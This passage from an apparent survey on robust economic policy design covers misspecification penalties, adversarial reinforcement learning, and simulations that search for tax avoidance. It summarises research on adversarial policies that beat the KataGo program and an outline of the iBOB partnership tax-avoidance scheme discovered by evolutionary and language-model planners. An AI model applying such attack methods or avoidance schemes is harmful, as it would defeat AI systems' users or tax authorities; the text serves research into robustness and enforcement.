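Cerreia-Vioglio's group starts from a set Q of "structured" models, each of which has some substantive reason behind it, such as an economic theory. The designer also considers every other probability distribution p, but with a penalty that grows with its distance from Q. In the version that is easiest to compute, the value of a policy f is

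W(f) = min over p of { expected payoff of f under p + λ · min over q in Q of R(p, q) }

R(p, q) = sum over events s of p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

R is the relative entropy, which is low when p and q are hard to distinguish from data. λ expresses how much the designer trusts the structured models. When λ is very large, any p outside Q is penalized so heavily that only the models in Q matter, and W becomes the ordinary worst case over the family. A designer who maximizes a worst case over a family therefore guards against ambiguity but is neutral towards misspecification. This describes the worst-case version of training on a model family quite well.

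The relabelling example shows how the penalty works. Suppose Q contains a single model, which assigns some probability to there being a relabelling scheme. A rate of 0.667 raises 0.385 if there is no scheme and 0.148 if there is one. A rate just under 0.45 raises 0.334 in both cases. The table gives the value W of the higher rate for different degrees of trust.

| Probability of a scheme in the structured model | Full trust (λ infinite) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
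|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.373 | 0.345 | 0.290 |
| 1 per cent | 0.383 | 0.376 | 0.347 |
| Zero | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

If the probability of a scheme is 5 per cent and λ = 0.05, the higher rate is worth only 0.290, so the designer chooses the lower one. The designer in effect treats the scheme as 86 per cent likely. A designer who considered only average revenue would switch to the lower rate only when the probability of a scheme reached about 22 per cent. The criterion therefore gives substantial protection to a designer who has thought of relabelling but badly underestimates how likely it is.

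### Events with a probability of zero

In the bottom row of the table, distrust makes no difference. If q(s) is zero for some event and p(s) is not, the formula for R divides by zero and the penalty is infinite, so the designer never considers such a p, however small λ is. In the urn example, a gambler who uses relative entropy can allow for there being 40 red balls instead of 30, but not for a green ball, because none of the 61 mixtures contains one.

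A different measure of distance might give such events a finite penalty, but it would conflict with one of the axioms from which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion. The axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between two policies if they are certain to have the same results under every structured model. Suppose the designer could add a clause to the tax law to block relabelling schemes. If all the structured models give such schemes zero probability, the clause never changes the results under any of them, so the designer must be indifferent to adding it. Their main theorem accordingly rules out every p that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under all the models in Q.

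The obvious remedy is to add to Q a model that gives relabelling a small probability. One such model is enough, since W uses the least favourable model in Q. But, as with training on a family of models, this works only if someone has already thought of relabelling.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, used an earlier form of this penalty with a single reference model. They derive a bound of the form

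expected value under the true model ≥ cautious value − θ · relative entropy

where the cautious value and the slope θ both come from the designer's calculation. This is the sloping floor of the previous section, with relative entropy as the measure of distance. A lower θ makes the slope gentler but also lowers the starting value. They call it the "essential requirement" that the reference model and the true one agree on which events are possible, so the floor has no slope to offer for an event that the reference model excludes.

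Hansen and Sargent tested cautious interest-rate rules in a small model of monetary policy. The cautious rules did somewhat worse than the standard optimal rule when the model was correct, and better when it was wrong in the ways they had allowed for. But in that model the public looks only at the past and forms no expectations about policy, so the test does not cover the kind of response that worried Lucas. Hansen and Sargent thought it would be more interesting to study a public that looks ahead.

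### Near-rational expectations

Research on monetary policy has used the same penalty to limit the public's mistakes instead of the designer's. In this approach, the central bank trusts its own model of the economy but isn't sure that households and firms share its forecasts. It assumes that their expectations are near-rational, meaning that their beliefs may differ from the bank's by only a limited amount, measured by relative entropy. The bank then chooses the policy with the smallest loss under the most damaging beliefs of this kind, after allowing for the penalty. It doesn't need a theory of how people form their beliefs, so it can guard against ways of forming expectations that no parameter in its model describes.

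In a standard version of the model, inflation today depends on output, a random shock to costs and the inflation that firms expect tomorrow. The bank commits to a rule for how inflation will respond to later shocks. If the response is strong, firms that misjudge the odds of a shock also misjudge inflation badly, which makes it harder for the bank to stabilize output today. Above a certain strength, the most damaging beliefs can cause unlimited losses. A bank that could count on rational expectations would face no such limit on the strength of the response. The cautious bank therefore lets inflation respond less to cost shocks, though it still gains from committing in advance and keeps the same long-run inflation target.

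This result doesn't seem to depend on the simplicity of the model. *Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy in a Microfounded New Keynesian Model* derives the best policy without assuming it belongs to a particular parametric family of rules. It too finds that a central bank worried about the public's beliefs should resist surprise increases in inflation more than it would under rational expectations.

Under this approach, a government would take disbelief seriously if its subsidy were noisy, but would mostly dismiss it if there were little noise. In the three-equation example, the government lowers k from 0.8 to 0.2 but some investors go on expecting 0.8. If today's subsidy is 1, they forecast a subsidy of 0.8 for the next period, while the government plans one of 0.2. If the noise in the subsidy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the relative entropy between the two forecasts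 is 0.6²/(2σ²), which is 0.18 if σ is 1 and 18 if σ is 0.1. With no noise, the relative entropy is infinite and the calculation excludes disbelief entirely.

A bound on relative entropy measures how quickly people could discover their mistake from data, so it fits a policy that has been in place for years much better than a new one. Investors who deal with a precise government soon have enough evidence to see that k is 0.2 and should stop expecting 0.8. Disbelief is most likely just after the announcement, when they have no such evidence.

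The bank also assumes that the public agrees with it about what is impossible. People may misjudge the odds of a large cost shock, but they can't expect the bank to break its commitment if the bank gives this a probability of zero. The bound therefore doesn't cover a public that doubts the commitment, unless the bank has included breaking it among the possible events.

### When people are already cautious

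So far only the policy designer has worried that the model may be wrong, but the public may worry too. Hansen and Sargent argue that economists who doubt their own models would be inconsistent to assume that the people in those models have no doubts. Marcellino and Salmon base their reply to Lucas on people who have such doubts and act cautiously because of them.

In their argument, households and firms have a rough model M of the economy and a set D of deviations from it. Each deviation Δ stands for a different policy that the government might adopt. They look for a decision rule K that does as well as possible under the worst of these policies:

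min over K of { max over Δ in D of loss(K, M + Δ) }

The solution is a single rule with fixed coefficients. If the government moves from one policy in D to another, the problem hasn't changed, so people have no reason to change their rule. An economist who estimated the rule under the old policy can use it to predict the effects of the new one.

Suppose the investors in the three-equation example know that the subsidy might carry over at any rate k from 0.2 to 0.8. With g = 0.5, their ideal response h is between 0.1 and 0.4. To minimize their largest possible error, they choose 0.25 and keep to that response. When the government lowers k from 0.8 to 0.2, they still respond by 0.25, and an economist with old data predicts this correctly. Lucas's objection then does not apply, and a designer would be wrong to recompute expectations for every policy.

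Marcellino and Salmon also describe rules that engineers use to keep a machine on target. A household following such a rule keeps adjusting its spending whenever its savings are off target. If a policy changes how strongly savings respond to spending, a household with a rule calculated for the old conditions may never reach its target, while one that keeps adjusting eventually will. But this works only if spending less still increases savings. If a benefit falls by more than a pound for every pound saved, each adjustment could take the household further from its target. Marcellino and Salmon acknowledge that such simple rules may not be enough when the changes go beyond shifts in parameters.

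### Did people anticipate the policy?

This argument depends on the set D. Marcellino and Salmon accept that the Lucas critique applies as before if the government chooses a policy outside D. Suppose the government starts to follow each subsidy with a tax, so that k becomes −0.5. The ideal response is then −0.25. Investors who still respond by 0.25 make an error more than three times as large as any they had prepared for, so they would have good reason to reconsider their response.

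Marcellino and Salmon cite Christopher Sims, who argued that a rational public would allow for any reasonable change of policy, so real surprises would be rare. This is plausible for a tax rate that moves within its historical limits, but much less so for a new kind of tax. Marcellino and Salmon set new instruments aside because nobody could use an existing econometric model to simulate a policy variable that it doesn't contain. But a policy designer with a simulator of individual taxpayers can try out instruments that no government has used, and these are the policies that people are least likely to have anticipated.

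Even inside D, the argument holds only if people don't learn too much. A response of 0.25 is best only for investors who can't tell what k is. If the government announces a k of 0.2 and investors believe it, a response of 0.1 suits them better. Marcellino and Salmon would answer that a fully rational rule already covers every situation that people can foresee, including this one. Even if that is true, it doesn't help the economist much, because the old data show only how people behaved under the old policy and may contain no evidence of what the rule prescribes under a new one.

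Formenti's work gives another reason to expect behaviour to change. It studies games in which large populations play repeatedly, see only part of what their opponents do and treat their own beliefs as approximations. In equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given a set of beliefs consistent with the evidence available to them. A policy can change that evidence, for example by making other people's tax returns public, and so change which beliefs are consistent with it. People who distrust their models may then act differently even though their attitude to uncertainty hasn't changed. Formenti finds that more informative feedback narrows the range of equilibrium choices, but that greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't always have the same effect on the range. A designer who knows only that the public is averse to uncertainty therefore can't predict how widely its behaviour could vary.

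Caution among the public also does not protect a policy against new actions. Investors whose response stays at 0.25 however k changes may still discover that they can claim the subsidy twice by selling the same machine to a subsidiary. Their rule for investment hasn't changed, so an economist who studies only that rule would not foresee the problem.

### The price of full caution

A government could try to avoid all of these assumptions by preparing for the worst in every respect. Kocherlakota and Phelan (2009), in *On the robustness of laissez-faire*, study a planner who comes close to this. People in their economy know their own endowments and tastes, but the planner doesn't. The planner can observe some of their choices but doesn't know how, if at all, these relate to what people own. The planner also can't choose which equilibrium people settle on when a policy allows several. The planner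 judges each policy by its worst outcome and, as the title indicates, leaves people to trade without interference.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose half the population has an income of 60 and the other half has 140, but the government can't see who is in which half. It can see that half buy wine and the other half buy beer, so it considers taxing each wine drinker 20 to pay for a grant of 20 to each beer drinker. If the richer half drinks wine, the poorer half ends up with 80. If the poorer half drinks wine, it ends up with 40. A government that cares about the poorer half and assumes the worst will not impose the tax, because the poorer half has 60 without it.

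Now suppose the government is 90 per cent sure that the richer half drinks wine. The tax would leave the poorer half with 76 on average, so the cautious government gives up an average gain of 16 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of doing harm. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, explains that economists recommend worst-case policies when policymakers find it hard to assign precise probabilities. A government that can survey who drinks wine isn't really in that situation and would do better to run the survey. But it can't use a survey to find out how likely people are to use a tax scheme that nobody has invented yet.

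## Simulation tests on responses left out of training

Designers cannot avoid every assumption about how people will respond, but they can measure how much a policy depends on those assumptions by training it on some simulated responses and testing it on others. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which extends the AI Economist, lists domain randomization and adversarial methods among the techniques that could make learned policies more robust. In adversarial methods, an opponent searches for the policy's weaknesses during training. Researchers have tested both techniques, but what they left out of training differed greatly between tests.

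The mildest tests change the value of a parameter. In the tax example, a designer who trains on elasticities from 0.1 to 0.5 sets a rate of 0.667. If the true elasticity is 0.6, this rate raises 0.345, almost as much as the 0.347 raised by the best possible rate. Other tests keep the same list of actions but change behaviour in a way not seen in training, for instance by giving people a new motive or strategy. The hardest tests add an action, such as relabelling income. Relabelling cut revenue from 0.385 to 0.148 at the same tax rate. A policy can therefore do very well in tests on "unseen" people and still fail when people find a loophole.

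### Planning for people who choose slightly wrong

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *ERMAS*, trained planners against people who make small mistakes, always in the way that hurts the planner most. A revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, and the two versions count as one piece of evidence. The revised version illustrates the idea with a small game, presented here as one between a planner and a citizen:

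| | Citizen chooses left | Citizen chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses top | Planner 100, citizen 100 | Planner 50, citizen 99 |
| Planner chooses bottom | Planner 99, citizen 100 | Planner 99, citizen 99 |

The citizen always gains 1 by choosing left. A planner who relies on this chooses top and expects 100. But if the citizen chooses right, by mistake or for some small private reason, the citizen loses only 1 while the planner loses 50. A cautious planner chooses bottom, which yields 99 whichever the citizen chooses.

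More generally, the method considers every pattern of behaviour x in which nobody could gain more than a tolerance ε by switching to another action:

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(b, others) − ε, for every person i and every action b in A_i

Here u_i is person i's expected payoff and A_i is their action set. Game theorists call such patterns approximate equilibria. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. There are too many to check one by one, so the method trains simulated people to find the ones that are bad for the planner. Each person maximizes λ times their own payoff minus the planner's payoff. The algorithm raises λ when a person is giving up more than ε, and lowers it when they are giving up less and could do more harm.

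Proposition 1 in the revised version shows that these sets cover several departures from perfect rationality at once. Suppose that an unmodelled motive changes the value a person places on any action by at most 5. The motive can raise the value of the action they choose by 5 and lower the value of the best action by 5, so the designer would calculate that their choice is at most 10 worse than the best. A tolerance of 10 therefore includes this person, and the designer doesn't need to know what the motive is. This protects the policy against some changes in what people want, including changes that no parameter in the simulator describes.

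The proposition also covers people who look ahead to later periods, but it then requires a much larger tolerance. If they value next period's payoff at a fraction γ of this period's, the required tolerance is the largest possible payoff divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5 that is twice the largest payoff, and no choice can lower anyone's payoff by more than that. The set then contains everything people can do in the simulator, so the planner again assumes the worst possible behaviour from everyone.

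The action set stays fixed however large the tolerance is, because the pattern x combines actions already in the sets A_i and an unmodelled motive changes only the value of those actions. The relabelling example shows the effect of leaving out new actions. Suppose the designer knows that e = 0.5 and allows for taxpayers who mistakenly earn and report too little, provided that the mistake costs them no more than ε. At a rate of 0.667, a taxpayer's payoff is 0.128. A mistake would have to cost 0.058, or 45 per cent of that payoff, to reduce revenue as much as relabelling would. A designer who allows for mistakes this large sets a rate of about 0.48 and expects revenue of at least 0.199. But taxpayers still gain from relabelling at that rate, so revenue drops to 0.148. A tolerance of 0.08 would lower the rate to about 0.44 and prevent relabelling, but the designer has no reason to choose 0.08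 over 0.058.

The tolerance is a poor substitute for the missing action because it allows for people who do worse than they could, while relabelling raises people's payoff, from 0.128 to 0.272 at a rate of 0.667.

### The tax experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in the AI Economist's world of wood, stone and houses. They trained the planner with workers whose risk aversion η was 0.23, then tested its taxes on workers with other values of η and on workers whose learning algorithm gave 10 or 100 times as much reward for random behaviour. The table shows equality times productivity, the welfare measure that the planner maximized. The revised version also gives scores for several other learned policies.

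| Tax policy | η = 0.23 (as in training) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | 10 times the reward for randomness | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates of 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

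The abstract of the 2021 version reports that the method improves social welfare "by up to 15%". In the later figures, the gain over the AI Economist's taxes is 33 per cent for the most risk-averse workers and 3 per cent or less for every other unseen group. Averaged over the five unseen groups, welfare is about 3.5 per cent higher. For the workers seen in training, it is about 3 per cent lower.

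With the most risk-averse workers, the Saez formula, which was worked out on paper, scored 15 per cent higher than the robust taxes, and having no taxes at all did about as well. This was the only case where protection mattered much. Zhao and colleagues' description of the robust taxes as "consistently outperforming or tying both AI Economists and baseline taxes" is therefore too strong.

Some of the robust method's gain may also have come from making training work better, rather than from anticipating new behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary AI Economist directly on workers with η = 0.27, its taxes scored only 137 with those same workers, so training evidently worked poorly on that problem even when no behaviour was unseen. The tax experiment also used a tolerance of −30, which is stricter than an exact equilibrium. Taken literally, Proposition 1 then covers no mistakes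 at all, and the tests are the only support for these taxes.

Those tests changed parameters but not the actions available to workers. A value of η = 0.27 differs little from 0.23, and the randomness setting was higher than in training. No worker could hide income or sell a house off the books.

A simpler experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing new behaviour. Three players and a planner repeatedly make moves in a game whose payoffs come from a random table. In some tests, the players are spiteful, meaning they subtract a multiple of the planner's payoff from their own. The robust planner was trained against this form of spite, so its success there isn't surprising. In other tests, the players become risk-averse, which the training never included. With a large tolerance, the robust planner scored 460 and 481 against the two risk-averse groups, while an ordinary planner scored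 383 and 352. Training against spiteful players therefore seems to have helped with risk-averse ones. But with a small tolerance, the same method scored only 265 and 292, worse than no robust training, and the results were noisy even after the researchers kept only the best 10 of 20 training runs for each method.

### Robots that practise against an adversary

Much of the evidence on adversarial training comes from robotics. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* proposed treating every error in a simulator as an extra force on the robot. A second learner, the adversary, chooses the forces and receives a reward for making the robot fail. The designer no longer has to guess which parts of the simulator are wrong, but must assume that the errors act like forces on the robot.

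Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that this method can fail even against behaviour inside the family. They trained several simulated robots, each against its own adversary, which could add pushes up to a quarter as strong as the robot's own motor commands. They then swapped the adversaries. Each robot performed well against the adversary it had trained with and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same strength limit.

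Suppose a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls a side wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south knocks it over. In simulation, robots trained against three adversaries at a time still performed well when the adversaries changed. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance on new tests improved as the number of adversaries rose to three and then declined, perhaps because each adversary got less practice.

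The swaps show that any worst case found by a learning algorithm may not be the true worst case. The robot's score against its own adversary was only the lowest that one adversary had produced. The worst-case taxpayers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments come from a similar search, and a better search could find worse behaviour even within the approved set.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested whether practice against pushes helps with slippery surfaces. They raised the friction on some of the robot's parts and lowered it on others, in eight combinations that no robot had met in training. The figures are average rewards:

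| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Randomized friction and mass | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

This was a new kind of disturbance for the robots that had practised only against pushes, but they still did better than robots with no such practice. The hopper's reward more than tripled. This is good evidence that robust training can help with disturbances the designer never simulated. A plausible reason is that a slipping foot and a push both throw the leg off its path, so the same correction works for both.

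A tax loophole is harder to model as a push from an adversary. At a rate of 0.667, relabelling lowers revenue by 62 per cent. An adversary that could lower revenue by at most a quarter would leave the designer with revenue of 0.289 at that rate, almost twice what the relabellers pay. Relabelling has no effect below a rate of 0.45, but a designer trained against this adversary wouldn't learn that revenue recovers if the rate falls below a certain point.

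The half-cheetah's result in the last row shows that randomization can fail even on the family used in training. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the robot with friction multiplied by random factors from 0.1 to 0.9. When they tested it on the same range, it earned 3864, while a robot trained without any variation earned 5659. The randomized robot had become good at the slipperiest settings at the expense of the rest. With factors from 0.5 to 1.5, randomization worked better than any other method. The bound that Chen and colleagues derived for domain randomization assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance, which evidently didn't happen with the 0.1 to 0.9 range.

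### New attacks on defended Go programs

The rules of the board game Go fix every legal move, so an attacker can surprise a program only with a new strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained by a learning algorithm to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attackers won by steering KataGo into positions that it misjudged, even though they did not play Go well. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

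In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to resist the attack, in which the attacker lures the program into building a loop of stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. They started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions based on the attack, and raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found other versions. The resulting programs defended well against the original attacker.

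New attackers still beat them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one defeated the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91 per cent of games. It repeatedly led the program to give away two stones, a method unrelated to loops, and a human expert could reproduce the attacks. The new attack became less effective as the program examined more positions before each move, so extra computation gave some protection that the extra training had not. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general pattern in which retraining works against known adversaries but often fails against others.

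Tax law has a similar weakness to the defended program. The attackers could practise against a fixed version of KataGo, and accountants can study a tax code that stays fixed until the legislature changes it. Closing one loophole may do nothing about the next. But the problem is probably less severe for most policies than in Go, where one player's win is the other's loss. Taxpayers want to keep their money and have no interest in reducing welfare for its own sake. Many of the things they might do for their own benefit would leave the government no worse off.

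### Recent tests in simulated economies

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about unfamiliar responses in an economy, in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in a detailed simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced policies that became noticeably less effective after small changes in the model. Adversarial training made the policies more resilient to the shifts it included and, they report, "also to unforeseen types of shifts".

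How much this bears on structural responses depends on which shifts were used in training and which were held back. The abstract identifies neither and gives no effect sizes. If the training had altered only household spending, a change in how quickly firms adjust their prices and a new way for firms to avoid tax would both be unforeseen types of shift, but success against each would justify very different degrees of confidence. The robot experiments make success against the first type quite believable. Agrawal and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable evidence of protection against new kinds of disturbance, but not yet of protection against new actions.

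Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, plan a more demanding test. They have a small language model set policy in six macroeconomic simulators. It chooses an action, such as a change in interest rates, receives the result and chooses again. They intend to compare training on one simulator with training on several, scoring both on simulators that the language model has never controlled. These simulators have different equations, which is a bigger change than new parameter values in the same equations. The experiment has no results yet, and the relevant table cells still read "TBD". They hypothesise that training on several simulators will help with an unfamiliar one but "cannot remove model misspecification". That seems right, because the simulated people in all six can respond only in ways the equations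 allow.

Other recent research improves the methods without testing new actions. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025) let the uncertainty about each agent depend on how the others behave. This kind of robust training had been held back because the data it needed grew exponentially with the number of agents. The data needed by their algorithm grows far more slowly, which could make robust training feasible for larger populations, but the algorithm's guarantee still applies within a "prescribed uncertainty set".

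Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that powerful optimizers exploit even minor errors in a simulator. They therefore propose fitting the simulator in a game against an adversarial policy, instead of only minimizing its average prediction error. For taxes, this would mean giving priority to errors at the rates an optimizer would be likely to choose. That is sensible, but if no government has ever charged those rates, there are no records to correct the errors with.

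Another way to test a simulator is to compare it with later events. Mi and colleagues report that their simulated households reproduced the falls in consumption and output of 2020 and the rise in government debt relative to output, but the researchers had to supply the pandemic's effect on working hours. Without such help, the simulator had trouble with sudden turning points. Individual changes in working hours were especially hard to predict, and these are the changes a tax designer needs to forecast.

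The table classifies the tests by what they held back.

| Test | Training | Held back | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, taxes | Workers with η = 0.23 who act against the planner | Other values of η, more random choices | Parameter values |
| Zhao and colleagues, random games | Spiteful players | Risk-averse players | New kind of perturbation |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, swaps | Pushes from one adversary | Pushes from another | New strategy, same actions |
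| Vinitsky and colleagues, friction | Pushes | Uneven friction | New kind of perturbation |
| KataGo | Positions from the first attack | A different attack | New strategy, same actions |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Adversarial changes to an economy | "Unforeseen types of shifts" | New kind of perturbation, on their description |
| Dubey and colleagues, planned | Several macroeconomic models | Other macroeconomic models | New equations |

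None of these tests, except possibly one of Agrawal and colleagues' shifts, gave anyone an action missing from training. The successes in the table involved new parameters and new disturbances, while the clearest failures came against opponents who used familiar actions in an unfamiliar way. New actions would probably be no easier to handle.

### Policies that learn from feedback

Robots have sometimes coped with conditions well outside their training. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in randomized simulations to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and the real hand coped with some disturbances that were not in the simulations. The proposed explanation is that the controller had learned to adapt. If the simulated world changes from one episode to the next, a controller with a memory does best by correcting its movements based on their observed effects. This can work even in a world that was not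 in training, as long as the corrections are in the right direction.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, memory helps a policy recognize which member of the family it is dealing with. Vinitsky and colleagues' robots had no memory, so their success with friction must have come from a generally safer way of moving rather than from adapting in this way.

A tax policy can adapt too. *LLM Economist* argues that the elasticity of income itself shifts when tax rates change, so the best rate changes as well. Its planner therefore revises the rates after seeing the results of earlier ones. The relabelling example suggests that this could work against an action the planner has not been told about. When the costs of relabelling are spread evenly from 5 to 45 per cent of income, a rate of 0.667 raises only 0.147. If the planner tries 0.60, some people go back to reporting honestly and revenue rises to 0.180.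 A planner that keeps cutting the rate as long as revenue rises ends up at about 0.38, with revenue of 0.256. This is the best rate for a population with the loophole, and the planner can find it without any information about relabelling.

This depends on a gradual response. If relabelling costs everyone 25 per cent, revenue is 0.148 at every rate above 0.45. A planner that starts at 0.667 and tries 0.60 or 0.70 sees no change in revenue and has no reason to go further. Only a large experiment, such as a cut to 0.44, would reveal that revenue could more than double. A robot can try large movements in simulation and small ones many times a second. A government that revises its taxes once a year has far fewer chances to experiment, and each experiment affects people's lives.

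People also adapt, which is the harder problem. Workers in the AI Economist keep learning while the planner does, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) points out that this makes the planner's environment increasingly complex. People's responses may change before the planner has learned them. If relabelling gets cheaper each year, the rate of 0.38 will soon be too high.

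People may also change their behaviour to influence what the planner learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a warning by Andrea Tacchetti and colleagues that models of people built by imitating past behaviour aren't robust to strategic adversaries who expect to be modelled. Such people can exploit an adaptive policy. Suppose a large firm earns 100 a year and pays 40 per cent in tax, or 80 over two years. It knows the planner will cut the rate to 30 per cent if reported income falls sharply, so it delays 20 of its income until the second year, at a cost of 1. It pays 32 in the first year and 36 in the second, a total of 68, and is 11 better off.

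Revenue rises from 32 to 36 after the tax cut, so the planner treats the cut as a success, although the government has lost 12. The firm only delayed reporting income, and workers in the AI Economist already learn to shift income between tax years. This can't happen with a slippery floor, because its friction doesn't depend on what the robot will infer from it. An ordinary taxpayer is too small to change the rate this way, so the danger is greatest where a few large firms, or a group that can act together, account for much of the revenue.

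## Simulated populations that can invent new responses

A designer who can't list every response could let simulated people find responses for themselves. The designer gives them an aim, such as keeping as much money as possible, and a set of basic moves, which they learn to combine through experience. The model family then includes behaviour that nobody wrote down. How much wider the family becomes depends on which moves the simulator contains and what effects it gives them.

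### Workers who learned to time their income

Zheng and colleagues report that high-income workers in the AI Economist learned, without being programmed to, to shift income between tax years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. This was worthwhile because the learned tax schedule, on average, put the highest rates on yearly incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest rates on the brackets on either side.

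A simplified version has a rate of 20 per cent up to 40 coins, 60 per cent from 40 to 160, and 20 per cent above that. The table compares it with a progressive schedule, where the rate is 20 per cent up to 160 coins and 60 per cent above.

| Schedule | Tax over two years on 160 coins a year | Tax on 40 coins one year and 280 the next |
|---|---|---|
| High rate in the middle | 160 | 112 |
| High rate at the top | 64 | 112 |

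Under the first schedule, the worker who alternates pays 48 coins, or 30 per cent, less tax than the steady worker on the same total income. The steady worker fills the heavily taxed middle bracket every year, while the alternating worker fills it only every second year. Under the progressive schedule, alternating pushes income into a high bracket that the steady worker never reaches. Accordingly, Zheng and colleagues did not observe alternating under the American federal schedule, where rates only rise with income.

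The workers could find this trick by trial and error because even a small step towards it saves tax. Delaying 10 coins of income until the next year saves 4 coins, and delaying another 10 saves 4 more. But the simulator also had to allow it. The AI Economist taxes each year separately, lets workers store wood and stone to build with later, and bases their utility on the money they have accumulated, so a year of low income does little harm. The simpler economy, where each worker makes a single decision, has no second year, so the same learning algorithm could never discover the trick there.

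The workers also affected one another in ways that a tax formula would miss. When the planner raised the rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes were far below that bracket. A standard regression on the simulated tax records gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to these interactions. A designer who had randomized the elasticity between half and twice the regression estimate would have tried no value above 1.74, which excludes the value that worked best.

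Letting the simulated workers discover their own responses therefore exposed the planner to behaviour that a reasonable range of elasticities would have left out. But the workers could only move, gather, trade and build, so they couldn't respond by setting up a company to receive their income.

### Searching for tax schemes

Many real tax schemes are harder to find by small steps, because they save no tax until the last transaction is in place. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) built a simulator to search for such schemes in American partnership law. It represents taxpayers and partnerships as a network of owners. In each transaction, two of them exchange assets, such as cash for a share in a partnership. The program checks whether its version of the law allows the exchange, transfers the assets and calculates the tax.

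The researchers demonstrated it on a scheme called iBOB (Installment Bogus Optional Basis), which exploits the "basis" of an asset, roughly what its owner paid for it. Someone who sells a building for 200 with a basis of 120 owes tax on a gain of 80. When a share in a partnership changes hands, the partnership may adjust the basis of its assets. In outline, the owner holds the building through a partnership and sells their share to a second partnership that they also control. This raises the building's basis to 200, so the owner has no gain to report when an outsider buys it for that price. Paying for the share in instalments postpones the tax on the sale of the share.

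The search is evolutionary: it keeps the sequences of transactions that do best, varies them and tries again. A second search does the same for audit rules. If a scheme creates a deductible loss of d and an audit rule gives it a suspicion score of s, between 0 and 1, then

score of the scheme = d · (1 − s)

score of the audit rule = −d · (1 − s)

Suppose scheme A creates a loss of 100 and scheme B a loss of 60, and the auditor can watch only one of them closely. If the auditor gives A a suspicion score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.1, A is worth 20 to taxpayers and B is worth 54, so they switch to B. Once the auditor watches B instead, B is worth 12 and A is worth 90, so they switch back. Hemberg and colleagues saw broadly similar oscillations in their experiments.

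This approach needs no tax returns or list of known schemes. The designer programs only the permitted transactions, and 20 of them allow 3.2 million possible sequences of five. This is an improvement over adding avoidance channels to a simulator one at a time. In the relabelling example, a designer who had programmed wages, capital gains and the ways of turning one into the other would not need to think of relabelling as a scheme.

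The search still can't use a tax rule that nobody has entered into the program. Hemberg and colleagues cover partnership tax but leave out schemes that rely on agreements between related parties, the pricing of services, or state and local taxes. Researchers can add new assets and rules to the program.

Turning law into code causes another problem because the programmer has to choose one reading of every rule. Hemberg and colleagues write that promoters of tax shelters look for ambiguities in the law, but the code has already removed them. The search therefore can't find a scheme that depends on persuading a court to accept an unusual reading. Courts can also reject a scheme for having no business purpose, even if every step follows the rules, and that judgement is hard to express as a rule. The search may therefore miss schemes that would work and find others that would fail in court.

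### Language models that look for loopholes

*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025) replaced the two evolutionary searches with language models. One, the tax planner, proposes transactions that reduce both tax and suspicion, and the other, the auditor, writes patterns to detect them. The planner consistently found iBOB transactions and discovered variants more effective than those previously known. The auditor's patterns became more precise in response, and the contest again moved back and forth between avoidance and enforcement.

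This is good evidence that language models can produce avoidance nobody had programmed. A designer who had entered only the known forms of iBOB would have missed the more effective ones. But the planner varied one kind of scheme in a simulated tax network, and effectiveness was measured by the simulator. Improving a known scheme is also easier than finding a new kind, particularly if the language model's training data described the known one.

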